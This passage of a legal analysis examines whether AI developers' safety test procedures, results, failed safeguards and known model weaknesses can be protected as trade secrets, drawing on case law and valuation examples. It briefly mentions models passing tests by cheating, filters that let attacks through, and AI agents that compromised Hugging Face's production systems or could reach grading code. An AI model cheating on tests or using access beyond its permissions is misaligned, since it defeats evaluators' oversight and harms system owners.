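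In the simplest case, which Hattingh raised, the secret is just that a developer has achieved some capability. Tests for dangerous capabilities are likely to reveal such facts, because many dangerous skills are also commercially useful. A model that can troubleshoot virus experiments can help a drug company, and a model that can break into computers can help a security team.

Detailed results can reveal more. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model that differ only in a new training method, and the score on a set of hard laboratory problems rises from 35% to 61%. A rival that saw these results while deciding whether to spend heavily on the same method would learn that it works, and roughly how well. Scores taken at intervals during training would show when the gain appeared, and transcripts could show which tools the model had and how it approached problems. The rival would still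 have to do the training, but it could stop paying for experiments whose results it already knew.

Case law gives this argument some support. The statute protects "potential" value, so the model need not be on sale. In *Learning Curve Toys v. PlayWood Toys* (2003), a federal appeals court protected the concept for a noisy wooden train track even though only a rough prototype existed and the train did not run smoothly on it. An expert had testified that the idea would have earned a premium royalty. An early test of a half-trained model could likewise have value if a rival would plausibly pay for the results.

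The best argument against protecting results is that nobody can use a pass or a fail to build anything. A sentence such as "the model did not cross our threshold for biological risk" contains no method, and a rival cannot learn from it how the developer trained the model, how close the score came to the threshold, or whether the rival's own model would pass. Most leading developers already assume that their competitors' models are roughly as capable as their own, so the result may not even surprise them.

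This argument holds for bare verdicts, but not for all results. Companies can own trade secrets in prices and marketing plans, even though nobody can build anything with those either. They are valuable because a competitor who knew them would act differently. So it is useful to ask which decision a rival would change after reading a given result. A detailed measurement of what a new training method achieved might lead a rival to make a large shift in its research spending. It is hard to think of a decision that a rival would change after reading most statements that a model stayed below a threshold.

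### Bad publicity, regulators and lawsuits

Developers also have reasons to hide safety evidence that are unrelated to their rivals' research. A finding that a chatbot gave a tester usable advice on poisons could drive away customers, lead a regulator to intervene, or help an injured person win a lawsuit. Any of these could cost the company more than losing a test suite would.

*Earning Trade Secrets* (Fishman and Varadarajan, 2024) collects examples of companies claiming embarrassing information as trade secrets. Synnex, an IT company, objected to the release of its workforce diversity data partly because of the "public relations harm". Amazon and others claimed secrecy for workplace injury figures that the law required them to report. Fishman and Varadarajan dislike these claims but concede there is a "colorable argument" for them. A good reputation is worth money, and a company that hides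 an embarrassing fact keeps customers and recruits who might otherwise go to a competitor.

The statute's wording somewhat supports that argument, because it refers to people who could gain economic value from the "disclosure or use" of the information. A rival that learned about the poison advice could profit by disclosing it in an advertisement.

A developer may want to keep a safety result secret because it is bad. The Supreme Court considered almost exactly this situation in a footnote in *Monsanto*. If publishing test data reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the Court wrote, the loss comes from consumers valuing the product less. The company has not lost an edge over its competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret. The case was about the Constitution and used an older definition of a trade secret, so the footnote does not settle what the federal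 statute means. It is still the best authority on the point, and it weighs against the developer.

According to *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025), Hrdy takes the same side and would count only competitive market value, not reputational value. Recent decisions on public records law, which has its own test for "commercial" information, point the same way. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the prospect of public scrutiny did not by itself make the names of companies supplying an execution drug commercial.

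Other courts have been more receptive to companies' secrecy claims. Researchers asked the city of Seattle for data on where Lyft's drivers picked up and dropped off passengers, to check whether drivers avoided certain neighborhoods. The Washington Supreme Court held in 2018 that the data was a trade secret because of its plausible strategic value, although Lyft had not shown that it spent anything to create the data. In a sex discrimination case the same year, a federal court in Washington found Microsoft's claim to secrecy "very persuasive" for its diversity strategies and "less persuasive" for its raw workforce numbers. A court that applied this reasoning to AI testing would protect procedures more readily than results.

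Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that judges can distinguish competitively important information from information that would damage a company's reputation. Some information is both, and a court often cannot tell which it is until somebody has studied it. The two do overlap in safety evidence. A high score on a virology test, for example, can alarm the public and also give rivals useful information.

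One way to separate competitive value from reputational value is to suppose that a single competitor learns the information and tells nobody. If the developer would still lose something, because the competitor could improve its product or change its plans, the information has competitive value, even if it is also embarrassing. If the developer would lose nothing until customers or reporters found out, the value is reputational. The virology score might have competitive value. The anecdote about poisons probably would not, unless the transcript also showed something about how the model works.

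Most claims based on avoiding regulation fail the same test. A developer that conceals a result that would oblige it to install expensive safeguards gains an advantage over honest competitors, who pay for theirs. But this advantage depends on the regulator's ignorance and would survive if every competitor knew the result and kept quiet. Read very literally, the statute might cover a test report that exposes the developer to liability, because an injured customer's lawyer could "obtain economic value" from it. On that reading, every company would own a trade secret in the evidence of its own wrongdoing, and it is hard to believe that Congress intended this.

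Fishman and Varadarajan propose a different limit, which would protect information only if its owner made a meaningful investment in creating it. They find this requirement in older case law, although no current statute mentions it. Their rule would exclude many customer complaints and incident reports, which companies receive without seeking them. It would exclude far fewer evaluation results, because developers pay for those tests. A developer that spent millions on a study with alarming results would meet the investment requirement but would still have to show that rivals could use the results.

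### An invented valuation

Suppose a developer spends $3 million and five months building a suite of tests for dangerous hacking skills. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A rival needs a similar suite. The table shows what the rival would have to spend, depending on what it knows.

| What the rival knows | Its cost | Its time | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 million | 5 months | – |
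| The procedure, including tasks and scoring code | $0.5 million | 1 month | $2.5 million and 4 months |
| Only that the model stayed below the danger threshold | $3 million | 5 months | Nothing |

On these figures, the procedure easily meets the "more than trivial" standard, but the result does not. The $2.5 million is what the rival would save by having the secret. The developer's own $3 million matters only because the example assumes that the rival would have to spend the same without the secret.

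The procedure's value falls quickly if that assumption changes. If the rival could assemble a comparable suite from published tasks for $1 million in two months, the procedure would save it only $0.5 million and one month. If a free public suite would do the job for the same $0.5 million and one month that the rival would need with the procedure, the procedure would save it nothing, and the developer would have spent $3 million on something with no value as a secret. The time saved matters only if it lets the rival launch earlier.

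Now suppose the tests also show that the model can reliably find exploitable flaws in chip designs, which no model on sale can do. The developer has told nobody and plans to launch a product based on this ability in two months. Rivals would need six months to produce a competing product, so if they first hear of the ability at the launch, the developer has the market to itself for six months. If they hear today, it has the market to itself for only four. If each month alone in the market brings $5 million in profit, keeping the result secret is worth $10 million, which is four times what the procedure saves.

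So a result can briefly be worth more than the procedure that produced it. The result loses its $10 million value once the developer announces the product, while the procedure may remain useful to rivals for another year. Only part of the result has this value. Rivals gain from learning that the model can find flaws in chips, but not from the developer's conclusion that its safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level, so the developer could publish that conclusion and still protect its launch.

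Such a short-lived secret might not qualify everywhere. The common law definition of a trade secret excludes "single or ephemeral events", such as the terms of a secret bid. Most states have abandoned that definition, but Hrdy and Lemley report that New York still uses it. The federal statute has no such exclusion, so a developer with a two-month secret would do better to sue under federal law.

### Proving the value of each item

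The example assumes figures that a developer would have to prove in court. The precedent with the most similar facts is *Synopsys v. Risk Based Security* (2023), about a database of security flaws in open-source software. According to Faegre Drinker's *Fourth Circuit Holds a Trade Secret’s Value Must Not Merely Be Commercial* (2023), Risk Based Security acquired a public database in 2011, made it private, expanded it, and licensed it to customers that included competitors. It then accused one licensee, a Synopsys subsidiary, of using the database to build its own.

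Risk Based Security claimed 75 trade secrets. To show their value, it offered the price a buyer had recently paid for the whole company and evidence that at least 90% of its revenue came from licensing its database. The appeals court found neither sufficient. *Court Evaluates Evidence of a Trade Secret's Independent Economic Value* (Hecht, Brooke and Moran, 2023) explains that the company had not connected those sums to the particular secrets or to their secrecy. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it relied on its stock market value, or on sales of its model, to show that one test suite was valuable.

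The decision is demanding, because payment for access is normally among the best evidence of economic value. Hrdy and Lemley describe current licensing as direct evidence of value, and a California federal court once accepted it even for a church's unpublished scriptures. But Risk Based Security's customers were paying for a whole database, and the company had not shown how much of the price depended on the 75 items. A company that sells a single private test suite to AI developers would have a much stronger case. A developer that uses its suite only internally has no such sales to offer as evidence. It would still need some evidence linking the suite's value to its secrecy, though not an exact dollar figure.

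An executive's word is unlikely to be enough to prove economic value. McGuireWoods describes a 2023 case in which a federal court in Ohio rejected a chief executive's "conclusory" affidavit and asked for objective evidence of value, even though the affidavit covered financial information that courts often protect. Confidentiality agreements do not prove value either. In *Yield Dynamics v. TEA Systems* (2007), a California court refused to treat employees' signed agreements as evidence that software code was valuable, because the company might have made everyone sign them for everything. The court expected evidence of how useful the information was, such as "how much time, money, or labor it would save" (quoted by the consultancy Stout).

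Later appellate rulings have gone both ways. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled against the owner in *Applied Predictive Technologies v. MarketDial*. Crouch (2026), in *No Do-Over*, concludes from the case that an owner must define its secrets clearly and provide evidence that the specific information is valuable because others do not know it. The Fifth Circuit applied similar logic to damages in a case brought by Trinseo, as WilmerHale (2026) reports. Trinseo had combined the damages for all its alleged secrets, so the jury had no reasonable basis for an award on the four that remained. A developer that claims both a procedure and a result as trade secrets should therefore value each separately.

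The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Zunum Aero, Inc. v. The Boeing Company* (2025) was more favorable to owners. Zunum, a startup developing electric aircraft, had shared confidential information with Boeing, an investor. A jury found that Boeing had misappropriated 11 of 19 alleged trade secrets, but the trial judge threw out the verdict, partly because he saw no substantial evidence that the secrets had value. The appeals court disagreed. It held that the jury could infer value from testimony by Zunum's witnesses about the time, effort and money behind the secrets and their technical and commercial benefits, and from internal messages in which Boeing's employees discussed how hard it would be to replicate Zunum's technology.

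The decision applied Washington state law and is not binding precedent, but it stands after the court refused a rehearing in August 2026 (IPWatchdog, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Boeing's Bid to Rehear Appeal of Trade Secret Loss*, 2026). The decision gives development cost more weight than *Electro-Craft* did, though only alongside other evidence. For an AI developer, the most persuasive evidence would probably come from the rival's own files, as Boeing's messages did. An email complaining that comparable tests would take months to build would support a claim to a procedure, and one showing that the rival changed its plans after seeing a score would support a claim to a result.

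## Failed tests, failed safeguards and known weaknesses

Knowledge of what does not work, which lawyers call negative know-how, can be a trade secret. AI developers gain it when, for example, a training method fails to stop a model from giving dangerous answers, a filter lets an attack through, or a test turns out to measure the wrong skill. Read carefully, the doctrine covers far fewer bad safety results than it would on a loose reading. The loose reading would cover almost any of them, so it might appeal to a developer with something embarrassing to hide.

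American law was slow to accept that failed results could be trade secrets. The first Restatement of Torts, an influential 1939 summary of the case law, said that a company had to use its secret continuously in its business, a requirement that the results of an abandoned experiment could not meet. The Uniform Act dropped that requirement. The official comment to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (1985) says that the definition includes information with "commercial value from a negative viewpoint", such as long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. Such a result is valuable because a competitor that learned it could skip the research.

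Negative know-how would be the discovery that a method does not work, for example that refusal training wears off in long conversations or that models can pass a test by cheating. When a model fails a test of whether it can plan a cyberattack, the result is reassuring, but it does not tell a rival which methods to avoid. The problems with SHADE-Arena that Anthropic privately described to METR come closer to negative know-how, because another developer planning similar experiments could avoid the same mistakes.

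### The price of a dead end

Suppose a developer tries eight ways of training a model to refuse help with dangerous chemistry. Each costs $250,000 to test, and only one works. (The figures are invented.) A rival that tried the same eight in random order would spend an average of $875,000 on 3.5 failed trials before finding the one that works. If it learned in advance which seven fail, it would know which one works and save that money.

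A federal appeals court made the same point in *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986). Metallurgical had bought furnaces to recover a valuable metal compound from scrap. The furnaces worked badly, and the company fixed them by trial and error, for example by replacing one large crucible with several small ones. Former employees of the furnaces' manufacturer then built one with the same changes for another customer. The trial judge threw the case out, partly because he thought the law did not protect negative know-how. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that choosing one approach means rejecting others. "Knowing what not to do often leads automatically to knowing what to do," Judge Gee wrote. The court called the distinction between positive and negative knowledge "unintelligible" on these facts, but declined to say that it would never matter.

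It does matter when the list of options is open-ended, as it usually is in research. Someone who learns that seven methods fail still has hundreds to choose from. Knowing about one failed method is also worth much less than knowing about all of them. In the example, the rival has an even chance of trying any particular bad method before it finds the good one, so a warning about that method saves it $125,000 on average. The warning saves nothing if the rival would never have tried the method.

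Negative results about AI models may also go out of date. A training method that failed on last year's model might work on a larger one, and a rival that avoided it because of the old result could miss something useful. The drafters' example was research that "proves" a process will not work, but developers abandon many safeguards on much weaker evidence, perhaps after two disappointing runs before a deadline.

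### What courts have accepted

The largest award came in a case about heart valves. CardiAQ, a startup, hired Neovasc to sew animal tissue onto its experimental valves and showed it several prototypes under a confidentiality agreement. Neovasc secretly began work on a competing valve. The jury rejected CardiAQ's claims to three individual prototypes but accepted others, including its claim to the "development history" of the design, meaning the sequence of versions CardiAQ had built, tested and revised. The jury awarded $70 million, which the trial judge raised to $91 million.

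Neovasc argued on appeal that a development history is negative know-how, which Massachusetts law does not protect. Judge Taranto's opinion in *CardiAQ Valve Technologies v. Neovasc Inc* (2017) rejected the argument. CardiAQ was still using its past discoveries about what worked and what did not, and there was evidence that Neovasc's engineer had used both the dead ends and the breakthroughs to speed up his own design. Neovasc had also told its shareholders that its intimate knowledge of what had and had not worked gave it an advantage.

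The appeals court said it did not need to decide whether purely negative know-how could qualify as a trade secret, because CardiAQ's history included features that worked. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025), a law firm's survey of the cases, describes the ruling more broadly, as upholding a judgment on negative trade secrets. The decision is nonprecedential, but it is still a useful model for AI developers. A dated record of how a safeguard developed, with the versions tried, the results of each and the reasons for the changes, would make a stronger claim than a list of failures.

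Vague trade secret claims often fail. In *AlterG v. Boost Treadmills* (2019), a manufacturer of medical treadmills sued a company formed by three former employees. The law firm Jones Day reports that a federal court in California found the manufacturer's reference to "positive and negative learnings" too broad, and that courts often want more detail for negative secrets than for positive ones. That seems sensible, since a defendant can hardly check whether it used a secret described so broadly.

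In the most famous case, Waymo accused Uber in 2017 of using eight trade secrets that an engineer had brought with him. One was knowledge of which approaches to self-driving technology do not work. Waymo put the cost of learning this at $50 million, Courthouse News reported. The companies settled during the trial for $245 million in Uber stock, so no jury ruled on the claim about failed approaches.

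Practicing lawyers still disagree about whether California protects negative trade secrets. Mar and Pardini (2022) write in *Protecting "what not to do" as a negative trade secret* that such secrets are generally protectable there but hard for courts to define. Maxwell Pritt considers it unclear whether they can be trade secrets at all, given the state's strong policy of letting employees change jobs. Mar and Pardini are probably right, because the state's legislature adopted the drafters' comment along with the Uniform Act in 1984, according to Courthouse News. The main difficulty is separating a company's secrets from its employees' general knowledge.

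### Must an engineer repeat her mistakes?

Charles Tait Graves, a trade secret lawyer who later represented Neovasc in the heart valve appeal, attacked the whole doctrine in "The Law of Negative Knowledge: A Critique" (2007). Ferzacca (2020) sets out Graves's argument in *Transforming the Pile of Junk* and largely agrees with it.

Graves's argument starts from the rule that a person misappropriates a secret by using it. An engineer can stop using a secret recipe by no longer following it, but she uses her knowledge of a failed experiment just by not repeating it. To be sure of not using her old employer's knowledge, she would have to repeat each failed experiment at her new job, and arguably spend as much time and money as before. No reasonable employer would pay for that. Graves also argued that the doctrine leaves little of the rule that employees own their general skills and experience,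 because much of what makes an engineer experienced is knowing what tends to fail. If both objections hold, the doctrine slows innovation by keeping people in their jobs, which undercuts the usual reason for protecting secrets.

Some decisions justify the worry. In *Avery Dennison v. Finkle* (2002), a Connecticut court stopped a man from starting work for a rival pen maker partly because he knew the "dead ends" in his old employer's product research. The judge thought this knowledge would almost certainly affect his new job. California does not let employers block a job move on the theory that the employee will inevitably disclose secrets, so the big AI developers there could not easily do what Avery Dennison did.

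IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) defends trade secret protection for dead ends because a competitor that learned them could catch up without the original innovator's effort, investment and risk. The article accepts the resulting inefficiency and rejects the compromise of letting people use any negative information they remember as long as they take no records. Jones Day quotes the judge in the Waymo case as accepting that a company might use a negative secret by learning from it and avoiding fruitless work, so at least one judge thought "use" could have a workable meaning.

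Graves's argument against negative trade secrets is persuasive for general lessons but much less so for files. A safety researcher who has spent two years on filters will remember that simple ones are easy to get around, and most of her peers at other companies know that too. If she copies a database of 4,000 failed training runs, with the settings and scores of each, she has taken something nobody could memorize. Courts can mostly distinguish the lesson from the database using the rules on particularity and general knowledge, without abolishing negative trade secrets.

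Treating knowledge of failed safeguards as a trade secret can harm the public. If a researcher knows that a safeguard fails but cannot say so, her new employer may release a product that relies on it. *Spill Your Trade Secrets*, an article on how innovators share knowledge, proposes excluding technical negative know-how (knowledge of what does not work) from protection in fields where progress is rapid, many firms each hold part of the knowledge, and a local research community already shares openly. AI safety research fits the first two conditions well, but the third is more doubtful because developers publish some safety work and withhold plenty. The exclusion is a proposal for how courts should read the law, and no statute contains it.

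Developers also have to show more than a rival hiring their employees and asking them questions. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI for the second time. The judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The case concerned source code and other confidential information, but negative know-how usually passes to a rival in the same way, when the new employer asks what the person has tried.

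### Who gains from the bad news

A risk report might contain three unwelcome findings about one model: the developer dropped a form of refusal training because it made the model refuse too many legitimate medical questions; the released model's filter misses one class of disguised requests; and, in tests without safeguards, the model gave real help with making a biological weapon. The developer might redact all three under the same label, but each would benefit different readers.

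| Finding | Competitor | Attacker | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard tried and abandoned | Saves the cost of trying it | Little, if nobody uses it | Some insight into how careful the developer was |
| Weakness in the released model | Little, unless its own product shares the weakness | A way past the safeguards | A warning, and pressure for a fix |
| Model found to be dangerous | Evidence of what the model can do | Knowledge of which model to target | The fact that matters most to its safety |

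Only the abandoned safeguard is a natural example of negative know-how. It resembles the drafters' failed process, and a rival working on the same problem would save time and money by knowing about it. The claim weakens if the method was well known to be poor, or if the developer spent little time on it. The record of the failure can also help attackers more than it first appears, because if another company still relies on the abandoned method, the record is a guide to attacking that company's model.

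A weakness in a released model is a fact about a product that customers are using. The developer may describe it as knowledge of what does not work, and sometimes it does contain a lesson that would help a rival choose between designs, such as that no filter of a given design can catch a certain kind of request. A developer that wants to protect that lesson should claim it separately from the exploit, which is of little use to a rival with a different filter.

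A finding that a model is dangerous shows what the model can do, not which approach failed, so it is not negative know-how. Any value it has to a rival comes from what it reveals about the model's abilities, but it is also the result that a worried public would most want to read.

### Is an attacker a person who can obtain economic value?

Many weaknesses are worth far more to criminals than to competitors. The federal definition of a trade secret requires that the information have value because it is not known to "another person who can obtain economic value" from its disclosure or use. Criminals who learned how to make a chatbot write convincing fraudulent emails could make money from it, so the definition, read literally, seems to cover that weakness.

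The wording comes from the Uniform Act, where it evidently refers to competitors. The Act's comment on injunctions describes an industry with three members, one of which has a secret. According to the comment, the trade secret no longer exists once the other two know it, because everyone who could derive economic value from the information is then aware of it. The comment does not count a thief outside the industry among those people.

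The literal reading also has strange consequences, such as giving a shop a trade secret in the fact that its back door lock is broken. It would protect a weakness that a fraudster could profit from, but not one useful only to a terrorist who wanted to kill people and expected no profit, even though the second is much more dangerous to publish.

A developer could make two other arguments. The first is that bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws in their own products, show that knowledge of a weakness has a market price. But the company buys the report so that it can fix the flaw, and the price doesn't measure what a rival would gain. The second is that attacks would drive the developer's customers to competitors. They might, but the attacks would cause that loss even if every competitor had known about the weakness for years.

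Value to an attacker is probably not enough on its own to meet the definition of a trade secret. But the wording could be read the other way, and a judge might be tempted to read it that way if the defendant had sold a working attack to criminals.

### Keeping a secret for safety's sake

This doesn't mean that a developer should publish its weaknesses, but the honest reason for withholding most of them is security rather than trade secrecy. The two are easy to confuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes under "security risks" evaluators leaking flaws in a filter to adversaries, evaluators carrying design knowledge from one company to another, and reputational damage if worrying model behavior becomes public. Only the transfer of design knowledge is a typical trade secret problem. Leaked filter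 flaws are a safety problem, and reputational damage is mostly the company's own concern.

Security and trade secrecy can call for different disclosures when a developer finds a weakness that affects every company's models. The developer has a good safety reason to warn its rivals at once and keep the details from everyone else. The warning would end any trade secret, because the rivals would now know about the weakness, but the security reason for keeping the details from everyone else would be as strong as before. If the developer instead hid the weakness from its rivals to preserve a trade secret, it would leave the rivals' users exposed.

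The two kinds of secrecy should also end at different times. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, review what computer security researchers have learned about hiding flaws. They accept that secrecy can slow an attacker down, but object to relying on it because the flaw remains and a malicious person can still find it independently. The accepted practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The security reason for withholding a flaw therefore usually weakens after a certain date, whereas a trade secret can last as long as rivals don't know it.

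AI models make this harder because a developer may be unable to remove a weakness cleanly, so the delay may become indefinite. Even so, an outside expert can check a developer's claim that it is still fixing a weakness without deciding whether a competitor would pay for the information. Some transparency laws therefore list public safety and cybersecurity as grounds for redaction separate from trade secrets.

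### Can evidence of danger be a trade secret?

Some people would go further and argue that evidence of danger or wrongdoing should never count as a trade secret, whatever its commercial value. Trade secret law exists partly to maintain "standards of commercial ethics", a phrase the Uniform Act's comment takes from the Supreme Court, and it seems perverse to use such a law to hide a hazard from the people exposed to it. The footnote in *Monsanto* about pesticides with harmful side effects supports a similar conclusion, though it rests on the absence of a competitive loss rather than the public's need to know.

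The usual authority for a public safety exception is the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, published in 1995. Section 39 defines a trade secret, and section 40 covers wrongful appropriation (Meier 1996, *Looking Back and Forth*). According to a comment to section 40, courts are likely to recognize a privilege to disclose someone else's secret when the information is relevant to public health or safety, or to a crime or civil wrong. The privilege excuses the person who discloses the information, but the information can still be a trade secret. Courts would not need the privilege if dangerous facts fell outside the definition.

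Neither the Uniform Act nor the federal statute mentions the public interest in its definition of a trade secret. The Uniform Act's drafters raised it when they discussed injunctions, citing a case in which a court would not stop a company from supplying a weapons control system because soldiers in Vietnam depended on it. In the heart valve case, CardiAQ asked the court to halt Neovasc's project for eighteen months. The trial judge refused, partly because the public had an interest in a potentially life-saving device, but CardiAQ kept its trade secrets and its $91 million award. Federal law also gives immunity to whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets when confidentially reporting suspected crimes to officials, which implies that evidence of a crime may contain a trade secret.

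In two older cases, courts protected disclosure without changing the definition of a trade secret. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company discovered that its client's oil well had strayed under a neighbor's land and told the neighbor, despite having promised confidentiality. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped conceal a wrong. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a man posted internal Ford documents on his website, including material on quality problems with an engine. A federal court in Michigan thought he had probably broken the state's trade secret law, but held that the First Amendment prevented it from ordering him to stop publishing.

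The definition of a trade secret therefore has no exception for danger, and the argument that it must contain one is weak. The lack of an exception gives developers only limited help, because danger does not support a trade secret claim either. A developer with a sound claim to a testing method has no trade secret reason to redact an alarming conclusion from the same document.

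## Whether developers keep safety evidence secret by reasonable measures

A testing method is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, even if no rival knows the method and every rival would pay for it. Developers have more control over this part of the definition than over any other. But they share safety evidence more widely than most company secrets, because outside evaluators, government institutes and contractors all need some of it. A developer can lose its claim by giving material to someone who never agreed to keep it confidential.

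Courts do not expect perfect protection. Judge Richard Posner explained why in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), an opinion that WIPO reproduces. Rockwell made printing presses and kept its drawings of spare parts in a vault. Engineers had to show identification and sign the drawings out, and both they and the outside machine shops that made the parts had to sign confidentiality agreements. But 200 engineers could make copies, and the machine shops kept their copies even after losing a bid, so tens of thousands of copies ended up outside the vault. The trial judge ruled that Rockwell had been too careless to have any trade secrets.

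The appeals court reversed that ruling. Posner reasoned that every precaution takes money or slows work. If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share one drawing. He wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security" and that, except in extreme cases, a jury should decide whether more protection would have been worth the money and lost work. Precautions are also evidence, because a company that guards a file closely probably considers it valuable, and a rival that has a copy probably did not get it honestly.

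The usual precautions are limits on access, confidentiality markings, signed agreements, and procedures for recovering files and closing accounts when people leave. Courts do not require all of them. *Trade Secrets Year in Review*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's survey of 2025 decisions, describes an insurer whose claim survived an early motion because its employees had signed confidentiality agreements. Those agreements may not be enough for the insurer to win the case.

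In *Snyder v. Beam Technologies* (2025), John Snyder did almost nothing to protect a list of more than 40,000 insurance brokers that he had from an earlier job. He meant to email colleagues at Beam, his new employer, only extracts for three states, but he left the whole list in a separate tab. He had not marked the files as confidential, protected them with a password or asked anyone to keep them private. When he noticed the mistake, he did not ask for the list back, and he told the chief executive that he had shared it on purpose. A federal appeals court held that he had not done enough to keep the list secret under either federal or Colorado law, as IPWatchdog's *Tenth Circuit Partially Reverses Denial of Employee’s Trade Secret Claim* (2025) reported.

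Only a minority of claims fail this way. Winston & Strawn's *Reasonable Measures for Protecting Trade Secrets* found that courts dismissed claims because of inadequate protection in 11% of disputed cases filed from 2009 through 2018.

A large AI company's secrecy measures are likely to be weakest in how many of its own employees can open a file. The defense raised this issue at the criminal trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. Ding's lawyer said nobody seemed to understand Google's labeling system.

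The jury convicted Ding anyway. Jurors said they based the verdict on the kind of information he took and how he took it, according to Miller's *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* (2026). The judge later threw out the espionage convictions but let those for trade secret theft stand, and Ding is appealing. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* gives the judge's reasons. Although the documents concerned hardware rather than safety testing, the verdict suggests that a jury will overlook untidy labeling when an insider has plainly taken something valuable.

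Outsiders know much less about how developers protect evaluation material in particular. Andrea Martinez notes in the *American University Business Law Review* that OpenAI told outside experts in 2023 that joining its red-teaming network, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, would probably mean signing a nondisclosure agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give evaluators access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer that went to court would have to produce those contracts, along with its access logs and its rules for departing staff.

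### Sharing without a promise of confidentiality

A company can lose a trade secret by giving it to an outsider who has no duty to keep it confidential. In the Eighth Circuit's *Farmers Edge Inc. v. Farmobile, LLC* (2020), a farm data company called Crop Ventures had shown its technology to an outside contractor without a confidentiality agreement, and it had no other policies for safeguarding secrets. Three people left Crop Ventures and founded a competitor. Crop Ventures' successor sued them, but the court wrote that "there is no secret to protect". The successor lost because the contractor was free to pass the information on, though nothing in the opinion suggests that it ever did.

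Good computer security does not make up for a missing promise of confidentiality. The owner of a cargo-scheduling program kept its servers in monitored cages and limited access to people with approved passwords. But it let Lufthansa's cargo business decide who got an account, and it did not allege that Lufthansa or any other user had promised confidentiality. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the owner's claim because anyone Lufthansa let in could study the program and copy what it did. The order is not binding precedent, but its reasoning fits AI evaluations well. If an evaluator hires virologists by the hour to grade a model's answers, a developer's confidentiality agreement with the evaluator gives little protection unless the virologists are bound too.

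### Where safety evidence goes

An agreement signed before the work starts usually protects what a developer shows to an outside evaluator. The appeals court in *Rockwell* said that sharing a secret with a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose does not forfeit it, and that the recipients have a duty to keep it confidential. According to the law firm Finnegan, a judge at the US International Trade Commission approved of how the drug company Viking Therapeutics dealt with its development partners. Viking vetted them, had them sign an agreement first, and gave them only the information they needed. A developer could do the same with evaluators. If the contract lets the evaluator publish some findings, those lose their secrecy once published, but the rest of the material stays protected.

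The same rule applies when a developer voluntarily gives material to a government testing institute under a confidentiality agreement. When a law requires the submission, there may be no such agreement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. Martinez notes that the law allows redactions only in published documents, so the state presumably gets the full text. A court is unlikely to find a developer careless for obeying the law, especially if it marks the document as confidential. Whether the agency then keeps the document from the public depends on the exemptions in public records law and on any promise of secrecy, which was important in *Monsanto*.

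Sharing with rivals is riskier, though a contract can still preserve the secret. Greenberg Traurig describes a case in which two makers of electronic components discussed a merger in 2004 under a confidentiality agreement. After the talks ended, one company used the other's design to develop competing light sensors, and a jury eventually awarded the design's owner about $8.5 million of the competitor's profits. The agreement kept the design secret until early 2005, when the owner launched a product from which a competitor could have worked out the design in about a week.

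Developers also share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If one member describes a test to the others in confidence, the members can still keep it secret from outside developers. But if the other members are free to use the test, the originator loses its lead over them. And if the members include everyone who could profit from the test, no trade secret remains, as the drafters' comment on the Uniform Act implies with its example of an industry of three. The Forum seems aware of this problem, since, according to Martinez, it has suggested keeping proprietary datasets for biological safety tests private.

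Contractors who write test items know the items before the developer does, so they need to sign nondisclosure agreements before they start. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, had suppliers write the prompts for AILuminate, its benchmark of harmful requests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suppliers worked under strict nondisclosure terms and that MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups.

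Confidentiality agreements can also lapse when a person's job changes. One of the engineers in *Farmers Edge* had signed one as a contractor in April 2012. He left in August and returned in October as an employee without signing a new one, and the Eighth Circuit held that the old agreement no longer bound him. AI developers that hire their contractors as employees could easily make the same mistake.

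When staff publish research, only the published material loses its secrecy. *Rockwell* supports developers on this point too, because the court said that publishing one part of a document does not expose the rest. Accidental disclosure is the greater danger. A researcher who posts code online and forgets that one folder contains the private test questions makes roughly the same mistake Snyder made with his extra tab. The developer should take the files down at once and ask anyone who downloaded them to delete them, since Snyder's failure to react counted against him.

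An owner can take reasonable measures to protect a secret and still have it stolen and leaked. The owner can sue the thief, but the lawsuit does not make the information secret again. Once test items have spread across the internet, people uninvolved in the theft can generally use them, and other companies may train models on them.

AI agents are a newer source of leaks. After agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* advised companies to check what their agents have permission to do. Developers have a particular reason to follow this advice, because a safety test may involve giving a capable agent tools and watching whether it misuses them. If that agent can also reach the grading code, the developer's careful rules for human staff would be weaker evidence that it took reasonable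 measures to keep the code secret.

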